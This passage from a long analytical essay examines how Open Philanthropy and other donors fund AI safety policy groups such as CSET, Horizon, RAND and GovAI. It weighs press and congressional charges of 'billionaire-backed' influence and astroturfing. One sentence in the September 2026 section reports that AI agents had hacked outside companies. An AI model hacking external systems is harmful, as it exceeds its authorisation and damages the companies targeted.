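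Grantable lists another gift to Horizon, $6.5 million from the Silicon Valley Community Foundation in 2022. But Open Philanthropy's bodies already account for every dollar that Horizon reported that year, and Horizon's contributions in 2023 totalled only $3.9 million. The money may have reached Horizon in instalments or through another organisation. It is also unclear whose money it was.

Horizon depended on its donor's past grants, but it had saved enough to survive for years if the donor stopped giving. It spent $9.7 million in three years, less than the first Good Ventures grant alone, and ended 2024 with $19.9 million in net assets, enough for nearly four years at that year's rate of spending. In 2023, almost a tenth of its income was interest and other returns on its savings. CSET's three-year renewals gave it less protection than Horizon's early lump sum.

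### RAND and the Center for a New American Security

RAND is a research institute that works mainly for the US government. Cause IQ's *RAND Corporation (RAND)* puts RAND's revenue for the year to September 2023 at $467.2 million. Politico reported two Open Philanthropy gifts to RAND that spring, $5.5 million for work on emerging technology and $10 million for biosecurity, which together equal 3.3% of that revenue. Open Philanthropy lists the biosecurity gift at $14 million, which would raise the share to 4.2%.

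Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives* records another $10.5 million in October 2023, a few weeks after RAND's financial year ended. Counting all four 2023 payments in Good Ventures' tax return against that financial year's revenue gives 5.7%, the highest share these figures allow. RAND depends mainly on US federal agencies, which supplied 88% of its US contract and grant revenue in 2023.

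Total revenue may be the wrong base, though. Government clients decide what their contracts cover, while donations let RAND choose its own questions, including ones it considers too new for its clients to address. RAND received $74.6 million in contributions in 2023, up from $14.8 million in 2022. Open Philanthropy's two spring gifts made up 21% to 26% of the 2023 total, depending on which biosecurity figure is right, and account for at most a third of the increase. By this measure, Open Philanthropy was an important donor to RAND but provided a minority of its contributions.

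The share was even higher in some parts of RAND. Both of the emerging-technology gifts were for Matheny, by then RAND's president, to spend at his discretion. According to Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Fellowships and Research*, he used the first to launch a policy training programme and a research fund. He divided the second among policy training, research, RAND's graduate school and a new centre for China studies. Open Philanthropy later gave $6 million that he assigned to one unit, RAND's Technology and Security Policy Center. A unit can depend almost completely on a donor even when its parent does not. RAND could afford to lose the money, but staff paid from it might have to leave.

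The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank on defence policy, was founded in 2007, years before Open Philanthropy existed. It received several Open Philanthropy grants for work on AI. Open Philanthropy lists one of $101,187 over 18 months for a working group of American, Russian, Chinese and European experts on the risks of military AI. That is about $67,000 a year, or less than 5% of the income of any organisation that receives more than $1.4 million a year. Other grants were larger, including one in 2020 that supported the work of Paul Scharre, CNAS's best-known writer on military AI. A CNAS spokesperson told Politico that it takes money from "a broad range of sources". CNAS, like RAND, therefore received Open Philanthropy's support without depending on it, though the exact share of its income that came from Open Philanthropy is not established here.

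### Groups whose totals are harder to establish

GovAI received $3 million from Good Ventures in May 2023, seventeen months after its previous grant. If the new grant had to last equally long, it was worth about $2.1 million a year, which would be less than half of GovAI's income only if that income exceeded $4.2 million a year. That is possible, but a common estimate in the field in late 2024 was that groups eligible for Good Ventures' money often got about 80% of their funding from it. GovAI therefore probably got most of its income from Good Ventures.

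The Center for AI Safety received $5.2 million from Open Philanthropy in late 2022 and two more grants in 2023, for a total of $11.1 million in about twelve months. If the $1.9 million exit grant was enough for a year, the earlier $9.2 million would have covered several years, which suggests that Open Philanthropy was the main funder until it stopped funding the centre. This comparison is rough because the centre also paid for things besides its own operations.

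It is unclear how much the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a research group that advises on how governments should handle advanced AI, depended on one donor. In 2023 it was a project of Rethink Priorities, a research charity with roots in effective altruism, and its money passed through the charity's accounts. Rethink Priorities relied heavily on Good Ventures for some of its other work.

The Future of Life Institute depended on Buterin rather than Open Philanthropy. Measured by D = g / R, its dependence on him was about as high as CSET's on Open Philanthropy, but he had already given the money, so he could not end the institute's work by declining to renew. The Center for AI Policy, a small group that lobbied Congress for binding rules on advanced AI, did not rely on Open Philanthropy either, and it had no endowment or large institutional donor.

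The table sorts these organisations by their relation to Open Philanthropy. The first class is based on how an organisation began, and the others on how much of its income came from Open Philanthropy. An organisation could therefore remain in the first class even if Open Philanthropy later provided only a minority of its income.

| Organisation | Open Philanthropy's money | Income over the same period | Share |
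|---|---|---|---|
| **Created by the donor** | | | |
| CSET | $101.9m, awarded 2019–21 | $107m to $124m | 82% to 95% |
| Horizon Institute | $11.9m in 2022, perhaps $7.5m more in 2024 | $29.4m, 2022–24 | 100% in 2022; 41% to 66% over three years |
| **Majority-funded (probable)** | | | |
| Center for AI Safety | $11.1m, late 2022 to October 2023 | Unknown | Probably over half until the exit grant |
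| GovAI | $3m in May 2023 | Unknown | Over half unless income exceeded about $4.2m a year |
| **Minority-funded** | | | |
| RAND | $15.5m to $26.7m in 2023 | $467.2m | 3% to 6% |
| CNAS | Several grants | Unknown | Probably well under half |
| **Independent of it** | | | |
| Future of Life Institute | Little beside Buterin's gift | Mostly Buterin's $665.8m gift | Small |
| Center for AI Policy | No known grant | Unknown | None known |
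| **Not classified** | | | |
| Institute for AI Policy and Strategy | Unknown | Within Rethink Priorities | Unknown |

The groups that policymakers dealt with most in 2023 fall at both ends of the table. Open Philanthropy funded CSET, Horizon and RAND. CSET and Horizon owed their existence to it, while RAND would have been much the same size without it.

### Were rival groups any less dependent?

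When Politico asked about Horizon in 2023, both Zwetsloot and an Open Philanthropy spokesman pointed to the fellowships of TechCongress and the American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS). Cause IQ's *Horizon Institute for Public Service* lists Horizon grants to both organisations, with a $240,000 fellowship grant to TechCongress and $150,000 in general support for the AAAS, as well as $544,000 for the Federation of American Scientists. Horizon's savings at the start of 2023 came from Open Philanthropy's bodies, so much of this money probably came from Open Philanthropy originally. The grants may be a small part of what those organisations spend, but they make the fellowships less separate than the comparison implied.

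In December 2023 Politico reported that the AAAS had placed six AI fellows in Senate offices with substantial support from Microsoft, OpenAI, Google, IBM and Nvidia. According to *MS and Google Allegedly Bypass Salary Payments to AI Researchers*, a Korean newspaper's account of the story, the five companies supplied about 35% of the programme's operating money, with the rest coming from science foundations, nonprofits and individuals. Google and OpenAI had never funded an AAAS technology programme before. The federal government or science foundations funded most of the association's other technology programmes.

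Judged by the share of income from one donor, the AAAS programme was more broadly funded than Horizon. Five companies together supplied about 35% of its money, while one couple's foundation had supplied nearly all of Horizon's at the start. But this measure doesn't account for the five companies' common interest in how Congress regulated AI, which made them behave like a single donor for some purposes.

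The groups that criticised the focus on extinction also relied on philanthropy. The computer scientist Timnit Gebru started the Distributed AI Research Institute in 2021 with $3.7 million from several foundations, including Ford and MacArthur. In November 2023 ten foundations, including Ford, MacArthur and the Omidyar Network, promised more than $200 million for AI work in the public interest. Their grants supported research and advocacy on bias, workers' rights, surveillance and democracy.

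AI ethics groups could usually approach more than one large foundation that already shared their concerns. If Ford turned down a proposal, MacArthur might still accept it. A group working on extinction risk in 2023 had Open Philanthropy, Tallinn's fund and few others to ask. AI ethics funding was broader in that respect but no closer to the public, because it also came from endowments and rich individuals, and few of the groups had large numbers of paying members. The two sets of donors have since begun to overlap a little. The Packard Foundation, one of the ten foundations that made the promise in 2023, gave Horizon $75,000 in 2024.

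### Efforts to diversify since 2023

CSET and Horizon both said in 2023 that they wanted more donors. Murdick wrote in CSET's annual report that the centre would diversify its funding in 2024. Zwetsloot told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that the plan had always been for Open Philanthropy to be one of several funders, and that Horizon now had to raise money "from a wide range of sources". Neither named a target share.

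Open Philanthropy, CSET's first donor, is not among the 2025 donors listed in CSET's *2025 Annual Report* (2026). The largest gifts, of $1 million or more, came from Craig Falls, an individual donor, and Google.org, Google's charitable arm. The four donors in the next band included Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, and the Hewlett Foundation. Apple, Nvidia and the defence contractor Leidos gave smaller sums.

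The bands are too wide to show whether the thirteen gifts of 2025 replaced the money CSET had lost. The gifts total at least $2.4 million. They total at most about $24 million, because Falls and Google.org have each given less than $10 million overall. CSET had been receiving about $14.6 million a year from Open Philanthropy, so its 2025 income from gifts could have been well below or well above that.

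Open Philanthropy remains CSET's main donor over its whole history. The 2026 version of CSET's *Funding Policy* still puts Open Philanthropy alone in the top band, but that band now begins at $10 million instead of $100 million, so the list no longer shows how far ahead it is. If we apply the earlier method to the new list and assume that Open Philanthropy gave nothing after 2021, its share of all the money CSET has ever received is between 61% and 93%. CSET reduced its dependence on one philanthropist partly by accepting money from companies whose products it studies. Its newer donors include Microsoft, Scale AI and a safety fund that the leading AI companies set up together.

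Horizon also gained more donors, though most were small. In 2024, 57% of its income came from the National Philanthropic Trust and 26% from Vanguard Charitable, both of which manage donor-advised funds. Five other named donors gave less than 5% between them. The Maurice Amado Foundation, which The Chronicle of Philanthropy had mentioned as a Horizon supporter in 2023, gave $10,000 that year and $15,000 in 2024. Founders Pledge, a charity that advises entrepreneurs on giving, may have brought in some of the new money by recommending Horizon. Its *Horizon Institute for Public Service* argued that Horizon could use more money without necessarily displacing its existing funders.

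A longer list of donors can exaggerate this sort of progress. RAND has more than 380 clients, grantmakers and donors. Its donors for 2025 include the National Philanthropic Trust (on Coefficient Giving's recommendation), Longview, Tallinn and the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, but these four names may represent only two sources, with Coefficient Giving's money behind the first two and Tallinn's behind the others. A fair measure of dependence would group donors by who decides where the money goes.

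Funders can also encourage recipients to find new donors by promising to add money in proportion to what others give. The Survival and Flourishing Fund made such matching pledges in its 2025 round. Longterm Wiki's *General support of Technology and Security Policy Center* records a grant of $1 million to RAND's centre, plus $22,000 linked to a matching pledge. The $22,000 is about 2% of the grant, so the pledge can have done little to change the centre's mix of donors.

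### When a large donor leaves

Good Ventures stopped funding several kinds of work in 2024. By one estimate, organisations outside its new limits had access to only about a quarter of the field's philanthropic money, and had to meet a standard 1.5 to 3 times as high when they applied to the Survival and Flourishing Fund. That fund gave more than $19 million in its 2024 round, up from a planned $5 million to $15 million, and still turned away work its assessors wanted to support.

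Some groups chose to keep their distance from Open Philanthropy. More than twenty think tanks outside the United States work on AI safety, and many of them did not want to appear influenced by an American organisation. Keeping their distance cut them off from the field's largest source of money.

Organisations did not always close when they lost their main donor. The Center for AI Safety kept going after its exit grant. In 2024 the Survival and Flourishing Fund gave it $1.1 million, and another $1.6 million to the separate fund it uses for political advocacy. Rethink Priorities had a harder time when Good Ventures stopped funding research on wild animals and farmed invertebrates. The Navigation Fund, a newer foundation, agreed to support the insect work through 2026, but other projects had no secure money. In both cases, another donor from the same small circle funded at least part of the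 work.

The Center for AI Policy found no such replacement. It appealed publicly for donations in the spring of 2025 and shut down later that year for lack of money, less than three years after it was founded. It had never been a known grantee of Open Philanthropy, the field's largest donor, and so did not depend on it.

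## "Billionaire-backed": what the press and opponents charged

In the autumn of 2023 Politico made the funding of AI safety groups a political subject. On 14 September it published Laurie Clarke's *How Silicon Valley doomers are shaping Rishi Sunak's AI plans*. "Doomer" is a mocking word for someone who fears that AI will destroy humanity, and Sunak was then the British prime minister. On 13 October it published an article by Brendan Bordelon about Washington, with a headline that referred to a "billionaire-backed network". Senator Ted Cruz cited Bordelon's article in an official letter in 2024, and two years later The Dossier's *$7,600 Per Doomer Dispatch* used the headline's phrase for Tarbell, which pays the salaries of reporters who cover AI in large newsrooms.

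### What Politico showed and what it suggested

In *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, Bordelon documented that Horizon was paying people who worked in four senators' offices, two congressional committees and the departments of Defense, Homeland Security and State. He took much of this from Horizon's own website. Photographs also showed at least two of the fellows at the closed AI Insight Forum in September.

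Two documents strengthened the story. In April 2023, the RAND scientist Jeff Alstott emailed a plan for licensing AI developers to several members of the Omidyar Network, a group of policy organisations established by eBay's billionaire founder. He wrote that he had shared the plan with about 40 congressional staff, and asked the recipients to keep it off the public internet. RAND confirmed the email and said the plan was not yet final. In the other document, last updated in August 2022, Open Philanthropy wrote that the fellowship would consider candidates who shared its interest in global catastrophic risks. By the time of the article, both organisations said they did not screen fellows for such beliefs. Open Philanthropy had also written in the 2022 document that the programme valued "ideological diversity" and expected no particular worldview.

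Bordelon had less evidence about what the fellows did. He wrote that they appeared to be taking direct roles in writing AI bills, but his evidence was the photographs and a web page that listed drafting legislation among a fellow's duties. Senator Heinrich's office said that its fellow worked under senior staff, and Senator Young's said that its fellow had little to do with AI. Senator Blumenthal's office would not say whether its fellow was working on his licensing plan. The article established that the fellows had access to lawmakers, but it did not trace any clause of a bill to a fellow.

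Its subheading said only that the network was "potentially" boxing out other worries. Others dropped some of that caution when they retold the story. Four days later, Lazzaro (2023) wrote in Fortune's *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington* that Open Philanthropy was "covertly wielding influence", though anyone could look up the fellows on Horizon's website. She also discussed the fellowships alongside lobbying by Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft, as if the foundation and the companies wanted the same things.

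*Why are the elites suddenly so terrified about AI* (2023), published that December in the British opinion magazine Spiked, went further. It claimed that "weirdos have captured Westminster" and that their ideas would have languished without money from Moskovitz and Bankman-Fried. Nobody can test the second claim, but Bankman-Fried's money is weak support for it, because his Future Fund awarded grants for about six months in 2022, long after the movement had taken up AI risk.

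In February 2024, Bordelon reported in *AI doomsayers funded by billionaires ramp up lobbying* that the Center for AI Policy and the Center for AI Safety had hired their first registered lobbyists, and that each had spent close to $100,000 on lobbying in the last three months of 2023. Together they spent about 1% of what the five largest technology companies spent in an average quarter of 2022, when, by Lazzaro's figures, those companies spent nearly $69 million on federal lobbying, or about $17 million a quarter.

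Bordelon wrote that the Center for AI Safety and the Center for AI Policy drew money from organisations such as Open Philanthropy and Lightspeed Grants, which had Tallinn's backing. Open Philanthropy had funded the Center for AI Safety, but it has no known grant to the Center for AI Policy, so the second group's rich donor was presumably Tallinn.

### The charge that the money crowded out present harms

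The critics in Bordelon's first article mostly wanted more regulation of AI, but they thought Open Philanthropy's money was pushing Congress towards the wrong kind. Deborah Raji, a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, who had attended the September forum, feared that talk of extinction would distract lawmakers from bias, misinformation, copyright and privacy. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a Brown University computer scientist who had co-written the Biden White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, argued that Congress had little time for technology. If it acted on AI once and then lost interest, a law about hypothetical disasters would use up the chance for a law about existing systems.

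Raji also thought licensing would protect the companies that could afford to comply, and so strengthen existing monopolies. OpenAI and Anthropic, which both had ties to Moskovitz and Open Philanthropy, were the obvious beneficiaries.

RAND's spokesman responded that analysts can and should discuss catastrophic risks alongside AI's other effects. Mike Levine, a spokesman for Open Philanthropy, said it funded many groups that did not particularly share its concern about catastrophe. He also argued that licensing rules for the most powerful models would burden OpenAI and Anthropic but spare start-ups that build less dangerous systems. Bordelon wrote that many AI experts disputed this.

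Levine and Raji may both have been partly right, because the effect of a licensing rule depends on which models it covers. A rule that covers only the largest models costs a small company nothing while it stays small, but makes it more expensive for that company to catch up with the leaders. The leading companies did not agree about licensing either. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had urged Congress to adopt it, while Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, opposed it in June 2023, saying it looked like "picking winners".

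There is little evidence that talk of extinction crowded out other subjects. Biden's executive order, which came seventeen days after the article, dealt with both the most powerful models and the social harms of irresponsible use. But an executive order takes up none of Congress's time, so it is a weak test of Venkatasubramanian's argument. Congress passed neither a licensing law nor a general law against AI bias in 2023 or 2024, which makes it hard to tell whether one pushed out the other. The critics did get some attention at the Capitol. Public Citizen, the American Civil Liberties Union and other groups held a briefing there on AI and civil rights in late September 2023, and Senator Cory Booker attended. Raji complained that her side was less organised and had far less money.

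Two ethics specialists raised other objections. Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, said congressional fellows should not work on subjects where their funders have policy interests. David Skaggs, a former congressman who had chaired the board of the Office of Congressional Ethics, wanted full disclosure of who was behind the fellows. Both objections would hold even if Open Philanthropy were right about the risk of extinction. They would also apply to the AAAS fellows, whose programme took money from Microsoft, OpenAI and Google.

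Zwetsloot, who ran Horizon, replied that it did not pursue particular policies or direct fellows to particular offices. He pointed to the government's shortage of technical staff and said he hoped such fellowships would one day be unnecessary.

### Letters from Congress

The first official complaint came from both parties. On 14 December 2023, six leaders of the House Science Committee and its subcommittees wrote to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which Biden had told to set up an AI Safety Institute. They included the committee's Republican chairman, Frank Lucas, and its senior Democrat, Zoe Lofgren. According to *Congress warns science agency over AI grant to tech-linked think tank*, NIST staff had told the committee on 2 November that they planned research grants to two outside groups without any apparent competition. The agency then did not mention the plan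 at a public session or in a briefing for congressional staff.

The lawmakers objected to the lack of competition and to the quality of the research. They wrote that AI safety groups often "hide behind secrecy" and "fail to provide evidence of their claims". They named no intended recipient, but a footnote cited a RAND report on AI and biosecurity as an example of work that had not gone through academic peer review. Two unnamed people, a researcher and a policy specialist at a large technology company, told the reporter that RAND was one of the planned recipients and that its link to Open Philanthropy worried the committee. Lucas's spokeswoman would not confirm that RAND was involved.

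In a public reply to the letter, NIST said it had made no decision and was "exploring options for a competitive process". It is unclear whether RAND ever received a grant.

In July 2024 Cruz, then the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, wrote to four federal agencies about the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, which lets outside organisations lend staff to the government and pay their salaries. In the Senate Commerce Committee's letter to the National Science Foundation (2024), he asked for the names, titles and duties of everyone there under the act or similar programmes, and for a count of staff doing AI work. He suspected that agencies had used borrowed staff to carry out Biden's order, because they had completed its 180-day tasks after hiring only 150 people for AI jobs.

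Cruz cited Bordelon's article in a footnote to support his statement that fellows were shaping policy for their funders' benefit. He also cited a New York Post report that Moskovitz was paying the salaries of fellows at the National Security Council and two departments, and older reports about Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google. He concluded that "large AI technology companies" were influencing the administration from within to advance an "anti-competitive agenda". The Senate Commerce Committee's *Sen. Cruz Opens Investigation into Big Tech Funding Salaries of Biden Admin* makes the same claim in its headline. But Moskovitz had left Facebook long before, and the money came from his philanthropy. Cruz needed to show that the foundation acted for the AI companies in which Moskovitz had invested, and he did not try to do so in the letter.

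Cruz's criticism of record-keeping was better supported. Axios' *Ted Cruz probes tech money funding Biden AI staff* notes that the Government Accountability Office had told Congress in 2022 that the federal personnel office did not know how often agencies used the programme. Cruz gave the agencies until 15 July 2024 to respond. It is unclear whether they gave him what he wanted, and the executive order at issue lasted only until January 2025.

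Cruz used the critics' evidence but had different aims. He called "algorithmic discrimination" an alarmist phrase that officials used to justify policing AI, while the blueprint that Venkatasubramanian helped write treats such discrimination as one of the main harms the public needs protection from. Both men worried that the donors' favoured rules would entrench large companies, but Venkatasubramanian wanted Congress to regulate systems already in use, while Cruz thought the government was regulating too much.

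In a letter dated 21 November 2024, Cruz also asked Attorney General Merrick Garland for documents that would show whether the British institute GovAI had complied with the Foreign Agents Registration Act, which requires people who do political work in the United States for a foreign principal to register. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Cruz Calls Out Potentially Illegal Foreign Influence on U.S. AI Policy* quotes his reasons, which were that GovAI had commented on federal proposals, spoken at a Senate AI Insight Forum, met policymakers in Washington and co-hosted a conference in San Francisco with the British government's AI Safety Institute. Cruz described GovAI's American branch as a shell with a "virtual office".

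Cruz's legal argument has a gap, because the act requires the agent of a foreign principal to register, but he called GovAI itself the principal and then concluded that it should register. His argument would be stronger if he treated the American branch as the agent, or showed that GovAI was acting for the British government. His account of foreign influence also leaves out that the money probably came mostly from Good Ventures, an American foundation.

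GovAI told FedScoop that it was "a strictly independent organisation" and would cooperate with the authorities if required (*Sen. Ted Cruz takes aim at foreign influence on AI policy*). The Justice Department did not immediately comment. Cruz had asked the department for its documents by 12 December, and Garland left office the next month. It is unclear whether the department ever opened an inquiry.

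### The charge that the money manufactured alarm

David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI, blamed public mistrust on the funding. In October 2025 he and Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, separately suggested that some safety advocates were serving themselves or hidden billionaires. Zeff (2025) reported in *Silicon Valley spooks the AI safety advocates* that the safety groups he spoke to saw this as an attempt to intimidate critics.

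The next month Sacks wrote on X about a "Doomer Industrial Complex", a network of donors that he said had spent $1 billion to turn Americans against AI. *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike* (Roytburg, 2025) reports that Sacks's evidence was a survey in which 83% of respondents in China but only 39% in the United States thought that AI's benefits outweighed its harms. He blamed the difference on "propaganda money". The $1 billion figure came from Nirit Weiss-Blatt, whose total includes Buterin's cryptocurrency gift at its paper value. She called the network "top down" and said it was not a grassroots movement.

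The survey gives Sacks little support, because China and the United States also differ in their press, politics and recent economic growth, any of which could affect what people think of a new technology. To show that the donors mattered, he would need evidence that American opinion changed after their spending, or that people liked AI better in a similar country without such spending.

Open Philanthropy replied that AI had enormous potential as well as unprecedented risks, and that leaders across the political spectrum agreed. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, told Roytburg that most people worried about cheating, bias and lost jobs, whereas the billionaires talked about extinction. If he was right, most of the public's complaints did not come from the donors. His answer is now dated, though, because by September 2026 a Politico poll found that 63% of Americans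 saw at least a moderate risk of AI destroying humanity (Nolan and Forlini, 2026, *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*).

Adelstein also argued, without relying on polls, that a danger is no less real because some rich people believe in it. Some of Sacks's allies seem to have accepted at least that the danger was real. *In which I make the mistake of fully covering an episode*, a safety writer's critique of an episode of the All-In podcast, which Sacks co-hosts, credited its speakers with repeatedly agreeing that AI posed an existential risk.

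The Bull Moose Project published the largest figures of 2026 in *The $43 Billion Machine*, which claimed that a network of effective altruist donors and people connected with Anthropic had already spent $5.9 billion and pledged $37.8 billion more. Coefficient Giving accounts for $3.9 billion of the $5.9 billion. By the estimates given earlier, its AI safety grants totaled about $855 million by the end of 2025, or 22% of that $3.9 billion. Much of the rest went to causes such as global health. Anthropic's founders and others have promised the $37.8 billion but not yet given it.

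The group has also been inconsistent about what its numbers mean. The report's summary puts political giving at over $611 million and says that 99.8% of it went to Democrats. Buzzetti, in *Bull Moose Project Releases New Report*, applied the 99.8% only to Anthropic's founders, board and employees, and described the $6 billion already spent as support for Democrats and left-wing causes. According to Pixel Envy, the New York Post then gave a third version, reporting that the $611 million had gone to candidates, dark-money groups and AI safety organisations.

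Pixel Envy criticized the Post for not mentioning the accusers' own backers. The Bull Moose Project shares an address and financial connections with the Conservative Partnership Institute, to which Trump gave $1 million. The Post also quoted the head of Build American AI without mentioning that the group belongs to the network around Leading the Future, a political committee that opposes strict AI rules. According to *The AI factions* (Gage, 2026), the committee's large donors include the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, who together gave another $25 million.

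### September 2026

The argument grew much louder after 8 September 2026, when Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned and warned of AI's dangers in a series of posts on X that had 173 million views by 25 September. AI agents had recently hacked outside companies, and Altman, Elon Musk and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slower pace.

The administration answered by attacking effective altruism. A Pentagon account posted "Americanism, not effective altruism". Trump told Nvidia's chief executive that fears of an AI takeover were a hoax, and Sacks repeated his own phrase about an industrial complex, as Scribner (2026) reported in *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman*. For *Trump allies open new front on Anthropic CEO*, Curi and Caputo (2026) obtained a memo that was circulating in the White House, written by a Trump political adviser who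 worked outside it. The adviser claimed that the movement had "built the AI-doom pipeline" and listed Amodei among the people who built its network. Amodei says he does not belong to the movement. A Democratic donor with money in an AI company also criticized the movement, calling its claims about AI safety "bullshit".

Others looked for an organised effort behind Coxon. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel (2026) accepted in *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook* that Coxon's fears seemed sincere, but described him as a long-standing member of the effective altruism movement who chose his moment with its help. In late October, Wang's *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative* (2026), in the student publication Stanford Review, alleged that effective altruists had planned to win public support for a government-imposed AI slowdown.

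Safety advocates made the same accusation against their opponents. Johnston (2026), in *Who is behind the AI safety backlash*, used AI tools to gather more than 10,000 posts from X and sorted them into nine lines of attack, such as calling effective altruism a "doomer cult" or tying AI safety to the "woke left". Posts in every category spiked right after Coxon resigned. Many of the busiest accounts had ties to the White House, Leading the Future, Andreessen and Horowitz's investment firm, or Innovation Council Action, a political group with Sacks's approval. Johnston wrote for Model Republic, a publication of the Midas Project, which campaigns for more scrutiny of AI companies. He conceded that the safety side also had many well-funded groups, and that they deserved scepticism.

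Johnston's data show that people with ties to the industry amplified the attacks, but the data are much weaker evidence of coordination. He searched for accounts that were spreading the attacks, so he could not measure what share of all the criticism came from industry allies. A planned campaign would produce a sudden spike, but so would thousands of people reacting separately to the same major news story. He also found heavy posting by commentators with no known industry ties, and by a few on the left who thought the fears were industry hype. Goertzel's and Wang's accusations have the same weakness, because people who share a view and know one another often act together without a sponsor directing them.

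### What the labels mean

Taken literally, "billionaire-backed" means only that an organisation has received money from a billionaire or a billionaire's foundation. The label applies equally to RAND and Horizon, although Open Philanthropy supplied at most 6% of RAND's income in 2023 and all of Horizon's in 2022. It also fits Leading the Future, and many of the AI ethics groups, since the Omidyar Network was among the foundations that promised those groups $200 million. The label can even depend on market prices, because Tallinn kept most of his wealth in cryptocurrency and may have been a billionaire in some months and not in others.

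The label "billionaire-backed" is more informative if it means that an organisation would shrink sharply without one very rich donor's money, and that the donor can still withdraw it. This is narrower than the newspapers' use, and it separates these organisations from others that a billionaire funds but that don't depend on him in this way.

"Astroturf", a pun on "grassroots" and a brand of artificial grass, means a campaign that its sponsor organised to look like spontaneous public support. An organisation that never claims to speak for the public cannot be astroturf, however rich its donor is. Openly persuading people is not astroturfing either. If Open Philanthropy's grantees convinced a voter that AI was dangerous, her opinion would be her own, and she might vote on it. Sacks's charge that the donors manufactured public distrust would be a charge of astroturfing only if the distrust were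 fake, but in citing surveys he assumes that Americans really do distrust AI.

| Case | Billionaire-backed in the narrower sense? | Astroturf? |
|---|---|---|
| Horizon, a fellowship that its donor created | Yes at the start; less so once it had savings for several years | No. It places staff and does not claim public support |
| RAND, an old think tank with large grants from one donor | No, though some of its units may be | No, for the same reason |
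| Future of Life Institute, which lives on a past gift | Not now. Buterin supplied most of its money but cannot take it back | No. It published its 2023 open letter under its own name |
| PauseAI, a protest group that relies on volunteers | Only if it would shrink sharply without one rich donor | Only if a hidden sponsor organised the protesters |

Horizon is the hardest of these cases to judge against the first label. Its donor's decision created it, but it later had enough savings to continue for some years without that donor. Skaggs complained that the fellowship masked its ties to Open Philanthropy. That raises a fair question about disclosure, even though nobody mistook the fellows for a popular movement.

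PauseAI, which campaigns for a halt to the development of the most powerful AI, held its largest protest in London in February 2026. About 300 people came, according to *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. A grant to the organisers would not mean that the protesters were faking their support, and a sponsor trying to fake a movement would probably have produced a bigger crowd.

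Humans First is a harder case. It presents itself as a cross-party movement, and the conservative broadcasters Steve Bannon and Glenn Beck signed its founding document. The Dossier's *Astroturf and EA Dollars* says that Oliver Zhang and Arunim Agarwal incorporated it without announcing that it came out of the effective altruist world. NBC News' *MAGA and progressives unite to push back on big AI* reports the same writer's further allegation that members of the Center for AI Safety founded it as a "Trojan horse" for conservatives. If its founders hid its origins and presented it as a spontaneous conservative revolt, it meets the definition of astroturf. But Bannon and Beck signed openly, so at least some of its support is real. The allegation also comes from an opponent who regards the whole effort as a vehicle for censorship.

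The clearest match for astroturf comes from the other side of the dispute. Model Republic's *Who paid right-wing influencers to promote Nvidia chip sales to China* (2026) identifies more than 80 influencers whom sponsors had probably paid to share articles, some of them attacks on "AI doomers". Most of the posts looked like personal opinions and carried no disclosure, though one was labelled as an advertisement and mentioned Build American AI. An earlier Model Republic investigation, *The reporters at this news site are AI bots*, describes how an apparently invented reporter wrote to the advocacy group Encode from a website that used AI to produce articles against the industry's critics. Johnston found links between the site and a firm that works for Leading the Future. The site was a fake newspaper rather than astroturf in the strict sense, since nobody pretended that its articles came from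 the public.

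## Influence: whether donors shaped advice and staffing

Bordelon and Cruz showed that the same donors had paid many of the organisations that advised the government. Donor influence is a further claim, that an organisation studied, said or hired something different because of its donor. It rests on a comparison:

influence = Y₁ − Y₀

A grant's influence is the difference between what the organisation did with the grant and what it would have done without it. Nobody can observe what it would have done, so people have to guess from the organisation's record before the grant, or from similar groups that never got one.

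A donor that picks people who already agree with it does not change their opinions, but it can change what officials hear. Suppose ten think tanks of equal size advise Congress, and three of them regard extinction as the main danger from AI. If a donor doubles the size of those three, their share of the analysts rises from 30% to about 46%. The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) acknowledges that donors often back people who already agree with them, and notes the complaint that this gives rich people's preferences more weight.

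Donors could shape policy work by five routes, and each needs its own kind of evidence.

| Route | How it could work | What would show it |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing grantees | The donor pays groups that share its views, and they grow | Comparable groups with other views that asked for money and got none |
| Choosing topics | The donor offers money for one subject, and researchers move to it | Staff who changed subject when the grant arrived |
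| Conditions on grants | The agreement gives the donor a say over hiring or lets it review drafts | The text of the agreement |
| Anticipating renewal | The donor asks for nothing, but the grantee avoids conclusions that might cost it the next grant | Findings that staff softened or dropped |
| Paying staff in government | The donor pays someone who advises officials | A decision that officials would not have made without that person |

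### Choosing people and subjects

The first route is the best documented, because Open Philanthropy gave its reasons. In 2024 it gave RAND another $2.5 million to spend at Jason Matheny's discretion, and wrote that it was impressed by his work at the intelligence community's research agency, at CSET and in the White House. Matheny became RAND's president in July 2022, according to the U.S. Congress' *Jason Matheny Biography* (2023), nine months before the first of the 2023 gifts. Those gifts therefore cannot explain why RAND had a president who worried about advanced AI. Open Philanthropy had backed him at CSET since 2019 and may have helped his career, but he had already run a federal agency before that.

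The donor also had some say over subjects. Bordelon told Schreckinger (2023), in *The billionaire bucks shaping AI policy*, that Open Philanthropy's grants often came with few conditions beyond the area it wanted a group to work on. The Chronicle of Philanthropy reported that most of Horizon's 2023 fellows had backgrounds in AI or biotechnology, and only one worked on space. AI and biotechnology are the two fields in which Open Philanthropy most feared a catastrophe, but the government was also short of experts in both, so a founder with no such donor might have chosen them too. Zwetsloot, Horizon's director, had studied the AI workforce at CSET and found that technical people had few ways into policy.

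### How a fellow reaches a government office

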